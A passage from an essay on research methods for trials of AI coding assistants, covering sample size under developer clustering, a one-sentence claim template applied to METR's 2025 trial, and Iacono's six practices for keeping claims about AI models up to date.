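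All of these figures are optimistic because tasks are clustered by developer. Suppose AI's effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log time. The average over J developers then has an extra squared error of 0.3² ÷ J, which more tasks from the same people can't reduce. In the calculation for a shift of 0.2, each wave's total squared error can be at most 0.00255. Sixteen developers would add 0.0056, more than twice that limit. A wave with 70 developers would need about 1,200 tasks instead of 600.

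Using the same developers in both waves helps because lasting differences between developers cancel out. But practice affects each developer differently, and only ten of METR's original 16 came back.

METR's follow-up suggests that later waves can be less precise than a first trial predicts. It had over 800 tasks, so scaling from the first trial predicts a standard error of about 0.044, but combining the intervals METR reported for returning and new developers gives about 0.058. With that much noise per task, detecting a shift of 0.2 would take roughly 1,050 tasks per wave. Longer or more varied tasks may explain some of the difference, but a planner would do better to budget for 1,000 tasks than 600.

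### What to report

Good reporting can't make a small trial precise, but it lets later researchers reuse one. *Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 recommendations and a one-sentence template for a trial's main claim. The sentence has to name the population, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period, and then say where the claim stops. For METR's first trial it might read:

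> Between February and June 2025, allowing 16 experienced maintainers of large open-source projects to use AI tools (mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet) made their tasks take 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%) than working without generative AI. Claims about other developers, other work or later tools need more evidence.

A headline such as "AI slows programmers down" omits nearly all of this. If a reader can't fill in the template from a paper, the paper either leaves out needed information or claims more than the study supports.

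The guidelines also ask researchers to record participants' skill, earlier use of AI tools and attitudes to AI before random assignment, and to say how participants compare with the people the claim is about. The guidelines have not been piloted or systematically reviewed by other researchers, and following all 33 would slow down a small team. For a trial of a fast-changing tool, I'd give priority to details that nobody can recover later, such as the model version used for each task and participants' experience when they joined.

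Iacono proposes six practices for keeping claims current:

1. Say whether the claim describes one date, current capability, a product's behaviour or a longer-lasting fact about people.
2. Publish the "Model Facts": the exact version, how participants reached it, the dates, the instructions built into the system, the reasoning settings and the tools.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on releases since data collection and which conclusions they could affect.
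4. For claims that are both important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance to rerun on a newer model.
5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a separate, dated version.
6. Set a trigger for the update, and write in the past tense about a named system.

METR could have followed the third practice by adding a few sentences about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The sixth practice is the most likely to produce new evidence, because it commits researchers to a decision before they know whether they will like the result. Iacono applied it to his own audit, which he promised to review by 17 July 2027.

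A follow-up could be triggered by a major successor, a big change in the tools around the model, a fixed date or the retirement of the tested model. The announcement of a retirement is especially useful for a field trial, because the old and new models can be run side by side only until the old one is retired. This is no longer possible for METR's trial.
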